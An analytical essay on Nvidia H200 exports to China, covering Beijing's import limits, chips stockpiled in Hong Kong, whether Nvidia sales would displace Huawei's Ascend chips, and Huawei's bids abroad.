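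In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each recently received about 10,000 H200s, and that a few other companies might soon get similar shipments. Each company's American license covered up to 100,000 chips. Beijing wanted the buyers to keep the chips outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators suggested keeping them in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

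Letting companies buy chips but leave them in Hong Kong is close to refusing the purchase, because the chips are of little use there. Tom's Hardware noted that the city lacks the electricity to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

Beijing had still not approved large imports by November 6, when Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment. According to AsiaOne's republication of the story, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries. The two ministries involved would not comment. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

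### Whether the figures fit together

| What the figure counts | H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American licenses for ten companies | Up to 1 million | Reported limit of 100,000 per company |
| Purchases Beijing approved in January | About 400,000 | Press report |
| Purchases Beijing was considering in July | Under 200,000 | Unnamed sources |
| Nvidia's stock in August, built largely for China | About 500,000 | Press report |
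| Chips ByteDance and Tencent had received by August | About 20,000 | Two unnamed sources |
| Licensed sales in the quarter to October 25 | 80,000 to 96,000 | Reported revenue and an assumed price |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | Two unnamed sources |

If each chip sold for $25,000 to $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips. The number would be lower if the sales included other Hopper products or complete servers.

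This fits the reported deliveries fairly well. If "several" companies means three to five, they received 30,000 to 50,000 chips between them, leaving 30,000 to 66,000 of the chips Nvidia had sold unaccounted for. Some of these could be in Hong Kong. Alternatively, nearly all ten licensed companies might have received 10,000 each.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are much harder to reconcile with the revenue. At the same prices, they would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, at least six times the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported. That revenue would cover 600,000 chips only if each cost $4,000.

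Earlier sales can't explain the gap. ServerNews reported that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the previous quarter. That revenue had been growing and reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 25, so 1 percent of the previous quarter's total was probably less than $1.1 billion, enough to buy at most 43,000 chips. The two quarters together could account for no more than about 140,000 chips, less than a quarter of the reported stock. Kessler's testimony also implies that nearly all of the 600,000 arrived after the middle of July.

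The most likely explanation is that Nvidia had not sold most of these chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was already holding about 500,000 H200s in August, built largely for Chinese customers. Unsold chips count as inventory, not revenue. If Nvidia or its partners moved most of that inventory to Hong Kong to wait for Beijing's approval, the stock could be close to 600,000 while sales stayed under 100,000.

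One problem with this explanation is the 25 percent American tariff that licensed H200s incur on their way to China. On $15 billion worth of chips, that would be almost $4 billion if customs officials used the sale price, and Nvidia would be taking a large risk by paying it before its customers had permission to import. Perhaps the customers had already ordered the chips under contracts that count as sales only on delivery. Or the two people who spoke to Reuters may have included chips set aside for China that were still in Taiwan or the United States.

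The revenue is the most reliable figure here, while the 600,000 is one of the least reliable. Even if every chip Nvidia sold that quarter had entered the mainland, the total would have been less than a tenth of what Washington's licenses allowed. American officials weren't holding up the rest. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The asking price of an H200 server inside China had tripled in a year, so a lack of buyers wasn't keeping the chips in Hong Kong.

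### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

Kress did not explain the halt, but there are at least three plausible reasons. Nvidia may have seen no point in shipping more chips while so many were waiting for import approval. The American rule issued the day before had also raised the legal risk of anything connected with Chinese customers. And the company was facing a scandal over smuggling and Huang's conduct. On the day of the announcement, it set up a board committee to oversee export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the committee's new chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

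Nvidia left China out of its sales forecast, as many reports mentioned, but this is weak evidence of a change. Tao and Chi point out that Nvidia's previous forecast had also assumed no revenue from AI chips in China, and the company then sold $2.4 billion worth there. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped was new.

Beijing had been refusing most H200 chips for months before Nvidia halted sales to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The article presents the halt as Nvidia's choice to withdraw from China. That may be right, but the halt can't explain why so few H200s had reached the mainland by then.

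### Why Beijing holds the chips back

Beijing has not explained its limits on the H200, so observers have to infer its motives from what it allows and refuses. They usually suggest three: protecting Huawei, preventing dependence on American chips or hidden access to them, and gaining an advantage in talks with Washington.

If Beijing mainly wants to protect Chinese chipmakers, it should restrict Nvidia's chips most where Chinese ones can compete. It has behaved this way since July 2026. It was willing to let companies buy H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference. It also made them justify each purchase. Analysts told Feng that the easing was meant to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese designers caught up. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would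 rather build demand for its own chip industry than rely on better hardware from Nvidia.

A promise that Nvidia won't return in force makes it safer for SMIC and CXMT to invest, because they have to order machines and build factories years before they can sell what those factories make. This is true whether or not larger imports would have cost Huawei any sales in 2026, when it couldn't make enough chips for the customers it had. The protection also extends beyond Huawei, since the list of approved suppliers included Cambricon.

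Fear of dependence would lead to much the same behavior. A government worried about another American cutoff would accept some foreign chips for an urgent job but keep them out of the services its economy runs on every day. Beijing had reason to worry after Washington suddenly halted H20 sales in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that some of China's leaders found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting and that regulators then moved against the H20.

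The two motives would lead to different policies on chips outside the mainland. A company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia depends on Washington at least as much as one that owns them in Beijing, and the American rule of November 2026 showed how quickly that access can end. Yet the Chinese government let its largest internet companies rent abroad for years and told them to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong. This suggests that it was more concerned with protecting Chinese chipmakers' home market than with reducing Chinese companies' overall reliance on Nvidia. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Beijing may have accepted foreign rentals as a stopgap.

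Hidden access is the only one of these worries that Beijing has officially raised about the chips themselves. The Cyberspace Administration had some reason to ask about it, since members of Congress had proposed location tracking for exported chips. But if Beijing believed Nvidia could spy through its chips or disable them, it would probably not let DeepSeek and Alibaba train their most advanced models on them. Security fears explain the rules for government work and state-funded data centers much better than they explain the limits on private companies.

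Bargaining is the hardest motive to test, but Beijing could see that US export policy was open to negotiation. The licenses came out of diplomacy, with Trump announcing the H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, AsiaOne reported. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Washington had also held off on blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions, according to Reuters.

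Beijing mostly turned down the H200, though, which a government that had bargained for it would not normally do. It may have wanted to show that it could manage without the chip, hoping to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or looser controls on chipmaking equipment. But this theory fits almost anything Beijing might do, since easing its limits could be a reward to Washington and tightening them could be a way to hold out for more. If Washington offered Blackwell chips and Beijing then let companies import them in large numbers for inference, that would give the theory some support and count against the idea that Beijing mainly wants to protect its chipmakers.

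For now, industrial policy best explains the details, and fear of another cutoff is a strong reason for Beijing to pursue it. Chinese companies have ordered three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, and how Beijing treats those orders will be a further test. The cards are less powerful than the H200, so they are closer to what Chinese chipmakers can offer. If Beijing mainly wants to protect those chipmakers, it is likely to restrict these cards too.

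### Whether American controls caused the policy

Critics of the controls can fairly reply that Beijing shuts Nvidia out only because the controls led it to. If so, the Chinese limits are a drawback of the American ones. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* makes a strong version of this argument, saying that "aggressive decoupling" forced China into self-sufficiency.

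Beijing would very likely have favored Chinese AI chips once they were good enough, whatever the United States did, so it goes too far to say that export controls forced it to. China set up its chip fund eight years before the first controls on AI chips. Made in China 2025 covered ten industries, including some where Washington was not withholding supplies, such as electric cars and industrial robots.

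Before the controls, Beijing had a goal for chips in general but no known limits on what private companies could buy from Nvidia. Those limits appeared almost three years after the first American restrictions and a few months after Washington cut off the H20. By then, the controls had shown that Nvidia's supply could be cut off, and they had sent Huawei and Cambricon enough customers to make their chips a tolerable replacement for some work. Without that replacement, a purchase ban would have hurt Chinese companies far more.

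The controls therefore probably sped up a policy that Beijing had already chosen in outline, though nobody can say by how many years. American restrictions on Huawei and the surrounding trade war also pushed Beijing in that direction, so the limits on Nvidia's sales are only partly responsible.

Lifting the controls has not reversed the effect. Washington reopened sales of the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 that December, and both times Chinese officials were discouraging or blocking purchases within about six weeks. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, told Tao and Chi that Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if Washington eases its restrictions later, because developers are adapting their software to Chinese chips. Even if imposing the controls in 2022 was a mistake, selling more chips now might not undo it.

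### What this does to the third premise

The critics' third premise, that Beijing would let companies buy Nvidia's chips, was true until the summer of 2025. Chinese companies bought H20s in bulk in 2024 with no reported objection from their government, so the American controls of that period cost Nvidia sales that Beijing would have allowed.

Since then, the premise has been false for large purchases. Beijing let in tens of thousands of H200s, although Washington's licenses covered up to a million. Even the most generous plan reported in the summer of 2026 would have admitted fewer than 200,000, mainly for training. The premise still holds in a narrower form, because Beijing will accept limited numbers of Nvidia chips for work that Chinese chips do badly.

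When a company bought an Ascend in 2026 because it couldn't import an H200 that Washington had licensed, Beijing was responsible for Huawei's sale. Washington still withholds Blackwell chips, and nobody knows how many Beijing would admit. They would improve on Chinese chips by more than the H200 does, so Beijing has more reason to allow them for training but also to fear their use for anything else.

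The stock in Hong Kong is a simpler test of what Beijing will allow. If the 600,000 chips are there, Beijing could let them in without any new shipment from Nvidia.

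## Whether selling Nvidia chips would slow Huawei

If Beijing let the H200s waiting in Hong Kong into the mainland, Chinese companies would gain computing power, but Huawei might not sell fewer chips. Huawei loses a sale only when a company buys from Nvidia instead of taking an Ascend chip that Huawei could have delivered. The critics' fourth premise, that Nvidia sales would slow Huawei, depends on how often Huawei would lose sales this way and how much that would hurt it.

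### When Huawei loses a sale

As long as Huawei has more orders than it can fill, Nvidia's sales only shorten its waiting list. Huawei starts to lose sales once the list is gone:

*Ascend sales lost = Ascend orders that move to Nvidia − orders Huawei could not have filled*

If the result is negative, Huawei loses nothing.

Two Ascend 950s have about the same rated computing speed as one H200, so suppose companies cancel orders for two 950s for each H200 they buy, and Nvidia sells 300,000 H200s in a year. The table shows three cases, using hypothetical order figures.

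| Case | Ascends Huawei can make | Ascends ordered | Orders Huawei can't fill | Ascend sales lost | Net gain in China's computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe shortage | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 600,000 | None | 300,000 |
| Mild shortage | 2 million | 2.2 million | 200,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| No shortage | 2 million | 2 million | None | 600,000 | None |

The more business Huawei lost to Nvidia, the less Nvidia's chips would add to China's total computing power. Selling the chips is therefore unlikely to both hurt Huawei badly and add a lot of computing power.

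China appeared to have a severe shortage of AI chips in late 2026. Huawei's Eric Xu had said the company couldn't meet Chinese demand. Huawei had the same trouble a year earlier, when Nvidia had almost stopped selling in China. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which draws on Bloomberg, attributes Huawei's struggle to get chips to customers for much of 2025 to American sanctions.

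Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold 80,000 to 96,000 H200s to Chinese companies in the quarter to October 2026. If each H200 replaced two Ascends, Huawei would have lost orders for at most 192,000 Ascends. DeepSeek alone had ordered 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, and Huawei may not deliver most of those before 2027. So the H200s probably displaced few Ascend sales, if any.

Huawei also expects much larger orders. It is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 AI chips, according to 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm, said in September that six or seven Chinese developers would be training models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters within two years, and that such models need clusters of about this size. Six of these clusters would use about 1.5 million chips, about as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Liao has a commercial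 interest in predicting high demand, and the developers may order fewer chips, but his forecast suggests how long the shortage could last.

Some companies that buy H200s would never have ordered Ascends. Phillips-Robins expected that if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the chips would replace Nvidia chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or used remotely. If half of the 300,000 H200s in the table replaced such chips, Huawei would lose 100,000 sales in the mild shortage instead of 400,000.

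Nvidia sales should become more likely to displace Huawei's as Chinese memory production grows. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to more than triple its HBM output between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. But demand may grow just as fast. McGuire notes that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Developers can't quadruple their spending every year indefinitely, though, and a slump in AI spending could end the shortage much sooner than new memory factories would.

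A weaker Nvidia chip could also hurt Huawei more than the H200 could. Chinese companies have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are closer in performance to Chinese chips and suit many of the same jobs. Even if it took three cards to replace one Ascend, Huawei would lose orders for a million chips. Beijing has been most willing to allow Nvidia chips for training, where Huawei has the least business to lose.

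Buyers could hurt Huawei before any Nvidia chips arrived by putting off Ascend orders in the hope of getting something better. Trump gave them a reason to wait when he announced the H200 sales in December 2025. But chips were scarce, and a company that waited would lose its place in line. ByteDance was planning in December to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Ascends, and by April Alibaba and Tencent were also placing bulk orders.

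### What lost sales would cost Huawei

Culpium gives the clearest version of the financial argument for sales, though its writer rejects it. The argument is that when Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, Cambricon or MetaX, which spend the money on research and equipment and slowly catch up. If Nvidia returned, its Chinese rivals would lose that revenue.

Most of the revenue Nvidia lost in China didn't go to Huawei. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia would have forecast $8 billion more revenue for the quarter that ended in July 2025 without the export restrictions. Huawei's AI chip revenue for all of 2025 was about $7.5 billion, which gave it a lot to lose but was still less than Nvidia's estimated loss for that one quarter. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow by $4.5 billion in 2026. Even if all of that growth came from former Nvidia customers, it would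 equal just over half of Nvidia's quarterly loss. The $8 billion figure is Nvidia's own estimate and may include chips that buyers wanted to stockpile, but the gap is large enough to suggest that if Nvidia came back, most of its revenue would come from demand Huawei had never met.

Huawei can also fund chip research from its phone and telecommunications businesses. Cambricon has no such businesses to draw on, and some of its customers came to it because Huawei couldn't supply enough chips. If those customers could buy from Nvidia, Cambricon might lose business well before Huawei did. Selling Nvidia chips to China to weaken Huawei could therefore leave Huawei with fewer Chinese rivals.

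Nvidia sales are more likely to slow Huawei by lowering its prices than by reducing the number of chips it sells, because competition can push prices down even while Huawei sells every chip it makes. Huawei's 950PR chip cost around 50,000 yuan in March 2026 and at least 75,000 by September. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of them in 2026, so an extra 25,000 yuan per chip would be worth about $2.8 billion a year, nearly a quarter of its expected AI chip revenue. Part of the increase covers more expensive memory, and Huawei presumably sold many chips at the old price. But a large supply of Nvidia chips could plausibly cost Huawei a billion dollars or more, even if it sold just as many of its own. It would also make computing power cheaper for Chinese developers, which supporters of controls want to avoid.

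It is less clear that more money would speed Huawei up. Huawei can't legally spend it on the most advanced foreign chipmaking machines or on Korean high-bandwidth memory. It can hire engineers, pay Chinese toolmakers and equip its own factories, but these investments take years to produce more chips. Tighter controls on equipment and memory would further limit what Huawei can do with the extra revenue.

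Nvidia's sales in China could slow the learning of Huawei's suppliers only if they left the suppliers' production lines idle, because engineers find the causes of defects by running the lines. As long as Huawei sells out, the lines at SMIC, which makes its chips, stay busy even if Nvidia is in the market. The reported yield on Huawei's AI chips doubled in the year to February 2025, while Nvidia was selling H20s in China with little interference from the US or Chinese government. SMIC also gains experience from making Huawei's phone processors.

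Nvidia's chips might even help Chinese chipmakers. Culpium points to cuLitho, Nvidia software that speeds up the calculations for preparing the patterns that chip factories print on wafers. A Chinese factory could use it to make chips for one of Nvidia's rivals. This is possible, but SMIC lacks machines and has low yields. The calculations would also probably need far fewer chips than training large models does, and SMIC could run them on Nvidia chips already in China.

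Selling Nvidia chips would also leave fewer developers using Huawei's Ascend chips and finding faults in its software. This could matter more than lost revenue, since the money Huawei makes from phones can't replace the help of a customer like DeepSeek. But the companies most useful to Huawei have other reasons to keep working with it. Rhodium Group thought Chinese companies would use the return of Nvidia's H20 to build up computing power while still supporting Huawei, in case Washington cut them off again.

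Rhodium Group also described reports that Huawei was building software to run CUDA programs on its Ascend chips. Huawei did something similar with its phone operating system, HarmonyOS, which ran Android apps while developers wrote apps for HarmonyOS itself. In 2024 Huawei released a version that no longer used Android. If Huawei can translate CUDA programs as successfully, code that Chinese developers write for Nvidia's chips will also be useful to Huawei. But AI programs depend much more on speed than most phone apps do, so a translated program may run too slowly to be worth using.

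### What happened from 2024 to 2026

Nvidia's sales in China fell after 2024, first because of Washington's H20 ban and then because of Beijing's limits. If competition from Nvidia had been holding Huawei back, Huawei's growth should have sped up as those sales fell.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's licensed or permitted sales | About 1 million H20s | Probably about 500,000 H20s, nearly all before the April ban | At most about 140,000 H200s by late October |
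| All Ascends | 200,000 to 507,000 | About 800,000 | 1.2 to 1.5 million (forecast) |
| Ascends with HBM | 200,000 to 507,000 | About 800,000 | 430,000 to 750,000 (forecast) |

By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei's output grew by 59 percent from 2024 to 2025 and is projected to grow by between 50 and 88 percent from 2025 to 2026. That range is too wide to show whether growth sped up once Nvidia had almost gone from the Chinese market.

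The bottom row is more useful. Huawei will probably make fewer chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 than in 2025, even though it has faced little competition from Nvidia's official sales. All of its growth comes from the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, Huawei based its $12 billion revenue forecast on existing orders for this chip. So Nvidia's absence did not help Huawei make more of its stronger chips, though it may have helped Huawei sell a weaker one.

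Several other things changed at the same time:

- Huawei built many of its chips in 2024 and 2025 from TSMC dies and Korean memory that it had already acquired. It could have made those chips whatever Nvidia sold, so the stockpile makes the H20 ban look more helpful to Huawei than it was.
- Beijing began steering private companies toward Chinese chips in the summer of 2025. This also exaggerates the effect of American policy.
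- Chinese companies wanted more computing power every year, so Huawei would probably have grown even with Nvidia in the market.
- Washington restricted HBM exports in December 2024. This held down Huawei's output in 2026 and could hide some of the benefit it got from Nvidia's absence.
- Nvidia chips kept arriving through resellers and smugglers, so Huawei never had the market to itself.

Economists usually estimate a policy's effect by comparing companies it affects with similar companies it doesn't. Here they could compare the sales and research spending of Chinese chip designers whose foreign rivals' products Washington barred from China with those of designers whose foreign rivals could still sell there. That comparison is difficult because very few companies make AI chips in China, and almost all of them gained from the same restrictions and government support.

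Cambricon's revenue growth is good evidence that Chinese companies were willing to try another domestic supplier, but a simple comparison over time provides little evidence of how many would have stayed with Nvidia without Washington's H20 ban. In August 2025, soon after the ban, Fortune reported that Cambricon's revenue had surged about 4,300 percent, which is possible only from a very small base. The ban had also lasted only about three months, and Cambricon was gaining customers that Huawei couldn't supply.

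Huawei raised its output in 2024 while Nvidia was selling freely, and it still couldn't make enough chips after Nvidia had almost left the Chinese market. This suggests that selling more Nvidia chips would not have had a large effect on Huawei's production so far, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

### Dependence and leverage

Supporters of sales also hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. This could mean that developers will keep buying its chips out of habit, because their software and skills are built around CUDA, or that Washington will be able to threaten Beijing with a cutoff. Howard Lutnick's remark about "addicted" developers could refer to either.

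Chinese developers are used to Nvidia's products, but CNAS argues that this doesn't give Washington much control. It compares selling AI chips to selling generators. A power company can turn off a customer's electricity, but a generator seller can't control how the buyer uses the machine or stop them from buying another brand next time. A Chinese developer can likewise buy Nvidia hardware today and gradually add Chinese software and chips.

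Suppose a Chinese company owns 100,000 H200s and replaces a fifth of them each year. If Washington stops all sales, the company still has 80,000 working chips a year later, and it could replace the lost arithmetic capacity with about 40,000 Ascend 950s. A company that planned to double its stock would suffer more, because it would lose all of that growth. Neither company would have to shut down the services it already runs.

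Washington has far more leverage over Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad than over chips they own. A company that rents 100,000 chips in Malaysia could lose access to all of them within months, and the November 2026 rule gave data centers with large Chinese customers only 90 days to obtain a license. If Washington wants that leverage, it should prefer that Chinese companies rent. But cutting off rented chips also sends customers to Huawei.

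In Culpium's version of the argument for sales, Washington would threaten to cut off CUDA whenever Beijing causes trouble. The threat would be weaker against companies that expect it, because they can stockpile chips, keep a second version of their software for Huawei's Ascend chips and give Huawei enough orders to keep improving. They may still buy from Nvidia because its chips are better, so Nvidia could keep some sales even as Washington's leverage shrinks.

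Washington has already taught Chinese buyers to expect a cutoff. Rhodium Group notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate there would be no trade of chips for rare earths, weeks before Lutnick tied the H20's return to such a trade. Rhodium distinguishes "foundational" controls, which Washington means to keep to hold back China's chip industry, from "transactional" ones, which it may trade away. A company can't safely plan around a supplier whose products are subject to transactional controls, even when those products are back on sale.

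Threatening a cutoff may still be useful for a while. No Chinese supplier could replace large numbers of Nvidia's best chips in 2026, so a cutoff would hurt even a company that had prepared for one. Phillips-Robins suggested that the Commerce Department could approve H200s in batches and hold back each batch until Beijing made progress on rare earths or trade. Washington would then avoid giving up its leverage in one sale, but the plan depends on Beijing wanting the chips badly enough to make concessions. ByteDance and Tencent may want them that much, but Beijing is already refusing them and left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

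Washington also has to choose, to some extent, between keeping Chinese developers loyal to Nvidia and using the chip supply to get concessions from Beijing. Developers would need to trust that the supply is safe, while Beijing would have to believe it could be cut off.

### The argument in Washington

The case for sales is strongest when it concerns the next few years rather than Huawei's current output. According to Rhodium Group's summary, the Trump administration brought back the H20 in July 2025 because it reasoned that if Washington set a fixed limit on Nvidia's chips, Huawei would only have to make a chip that exceeded the limit to have the Chinese market to itself.

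In arithmetic alone, Huawei's 910C already does about five times as much as Nvidia's H20, and its Ascend 960DT should roughly match the H200 in 2027. But Huawei also has to make enough of these chips to take over the market, and the argument that denying Nvidia chips to China hands Huawei the market leaves that out.

Jensen Huang now calls Nvidia's Chinese rivals "giants", according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In his Senate testimony in December 2026, Huang said he wants the world to build its AI systems on American technology, but also that the United States should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. Selling China limited numbers of older chips could satisfy both principles. Huang's written statement doesn't mention Huawei, although Nvidia had centered its case to the government on Huawei a year earlier.

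McGuire, who helped design the American controls, replied that Huawei was falling further behind. He calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's total computing power. He sees Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls are working. He also told The Wire China that much of Nvidia's lead comes from the controls on chipmaking equipment.

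In a similar comparison, Lennart Heim estimated that the United States would produce the equivalent of more than 60 million Ascend 910Cs between January 2025 and the end of 2026. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would make the equivalent of at most 1.9 million in that period, or about 3 percent as many. Gregory Allen agreed that Huawei was a threat, "but not in the way Nvidia is claiming". He thought Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress by making claims so hard to believe.

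These comparisons are good evidence against Nvidia's warning that Huawei could supply the world, but weaker evidence against the claim that sales would slow Huawei in China, because a small company can still grow quickly in a protected market. CNAS addresses the second claim more directly. It argues that Beijing has a well-funded plan to replace foreign chips and will keep to it whatever Washington lets Nvidia sell, so sales would mostly give China more computing power while it builds its own industry.

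Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, opposes the controls but doubts that American companies would regain their market share if Washington lifted them. His view therefore gives little support to the idea that selling chips now would hold Huawei back, even if the controls were a mistake. *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Kumar, 2025) argues that China can make up for weaker chips with better software, cheap power and large networks of chips. Kumar also thinks the controls made Chinese chipmaking a matter of national pride and set off a wave of investment.

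Kumar is probably too optimistic about how easily China can manage without advanced chips, since Chinese companies were paying several times the American price for them in 2026. His point about investment is stronger. A Chinese factory owner deciding whether to expand cares less about how many H200s arrive this year than whether Nvidia will be able to sell freely in five years. Sales would discourage investment only if Chinese companies expected the sales to continue, and neither government has given them much reason to expect that.

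### Selling some chips, or older ones

Many people in Washington favor selling China a limited number of chips. Phillips-Robins thought the number of chips sold mattered more than the model. He cited an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than two million chips in a year if Washington set no limit. The American lead in installed AI computing power would then shrink from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold. If China bought only a couple of hundred thousand, he expected the United States to keep a large lead.

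Washington can do this through licensing. The Commerce Department can limit the number of chips in each license, set an expiry date and revoke the license at any time. The administration did something similar in the Middle East, where it promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates huge numbers of chips in May 2025, then took six months to approve the first 35,000.

But selling a small number of Nvidia chips would do little to slow Huawei. In a severe shortage, 200,000 H200s would displace none of Huawei's Ascend chips, and many would replace smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. Two million could displace a lot of Ascends, but only by giving China far more computing power than Huawei can supply. Limited sales make sense as a way to earn revenue or bargain with Beijing, but they are a poor way to weaken Huawei.

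Rhodium Group pointed out that the "sliding scale" would give Beijing one more reason to support Huawei. If Washington relaxes its limits whenever Huawei makes progress, each better Ascend chip would also let China buy a better Nvidia chip. Chinese companies that prefer Nvidia would have the same reason to help Huawei.

To keep up with Huawei, Washington would also have to almost double its limit on chip performance within about two years. Its January 2026 rule allows case-by-case licenses for chips with a TPP below 21,000. Huawei's Ascend 960 should stay below that, at about 15,600. But Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to come close to Nvidia's B200 in 2028, and the B200 has a TPP of nearly 40,000.

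A sliding scale based on performance alone ignores how many chips Huawei makes. Huawei could announce a strong Ascend chip and make only a few thousand, and Nvidia could then sell far more. Export officials have traditionally asked whether equivalent products are widely available in the country concerned. If Washington applied that test to both the quality and quantity of Huawei's chips, it could raise the limit only once Huawei was making comparable chips in large numbers. By then, Nvidia's sales would also be more likely to displace Ascends, because Huawei would have fewer unfilled orders.

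Another compromise is to sell chips but keep tight controls on the machines and memory that Huawei's suppliers need. Phillips-Robins wanted Washington to go further and seek a ban on all sales of immersion lithography machines to China. These machines print the fine patterns on advanced chips. He meant the ones made by the Dutch company ASML, and existing rules block their sale to only some Chinese companies.

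Selling chips while restricting equipment is more consistent than selling both. If the equipment controls work, Huawei will have a long waiting list, so Nvidia's sales will take little business from it. If the controls fail and Huawei expands, Nvidia's sales will start to displace Huawei's Ascend chips. Selling chips would therefore hedge against the equipment controls failing, but it would give China more computing power in the meantime.

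Other countries may also be hard to persuade to cooperate. Washington spent years asking Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to accept lost sales for security, and Phillips-Robins warned that they would be less willing once Nvidia was selling advanced chips to the same Chinese companies. Equipment makers already argue that the controls only help their Chinese rivals, such as Naura and AMEC. Washington would have to reject that argument for machines even though it helped Nvidia win permission to sell the H20 and H200.

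### Huawei's sales abroad

Nvidia warned Washington that Huawei could eventually supply the whole world. Huawei has been trying to sell Ascend chips abroad since 2025, but Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, found no confirmed sale by late August 2026. In 2025, Huawei approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia with only a couple of thousand chips, and it offered its second-best model because it couldn't make enough 910Cs.

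| Country or region | What Huawei proposed or considered | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025 | A couple of thousand older Ascends | No completed sale |
| Latin America, June 2026 | Considering whether to offer Ascends | No sale announced |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 Ascends for government data centers | Egypt announced a $1 billion data center with Nvidia technology |
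| Malaysia, September 2026 | Ascend 910Cs for a $494 million national project | No supplier announced by September 8 |

The Egyptian bid was Huawei's most detailed. It offered 1,408 950DT chips for training AI models and 600 more chips, either 950DTs or older 910Bs, for running them. If all 2,008 were 950DTs, their combined rated computing power would equal that of about 300 Nvidia B300s, and they would make up less than 0.2 percent of Huawei's 2026 output. Huawei promised to finish the work in 12 months. Meeting that deadline would have shown foreign buyers that it could deliver.

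The US State Department responded by trying to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo. On September 8, a week after Xi arrived, Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric signed agreements for a data center with Nvidia technology. Lee (2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*) gives its capacity as 200 megawatts, while Williams (2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*) reports an initial 20 megawatts. Both figures may be right if the companies plan to expand the center. It isn't clear that this project replaced the one Huawei bid for, so Huawei could still win a smaller contract in Egypt.

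Lee reports that Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, but many involve surveillance or city services rather than large AI data centers. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture by SenseTime, a facial recognition company. By comparison, McGuire calculated that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips Washington planned to sell to the Emirates would have half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025.

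Huawei's plans in Latin America were less advanced. The head of its cloud business there said only that the company was considering Ascend chips for the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei also planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters abroad at the end of November, so foreign customers may use its chips before any government buys them.

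Malaysia could become Huawei's first large foreign buyer. *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) says that the country was leaning toward Huawei for a system meant to give it more control over national data. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) adds that the number of chips was unclear. If half of the $494 million budget went to 910Cs at the Chinese price of about $16,000 each, Malaysia would get roughly 15,000. The sale would be a diplomatic success for Huawei but would use only about 1 percent of its yearly output.

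Foreign buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips also face legal risks. In 2025 the US Commerce Department issued guidance that using the chips violated American export controls, according to Rhodium Group. A foreign company with business in the United States might therefore avoid them even if Huawei offered a good price.

Selling more Nvidia chips in China could make it easier for Huawei to export. In 2026 Huawei had little reason to send scarce chips abroad while Chinese companies were waiting for them. If Nvidia took some of those customers, Huawei would have Ascend chips to spare for Egypt or Malaysia. It would probably have to sell them cheaply, since foreign buyers can often get Nvidia chips too, but Beijing might help with the cost.

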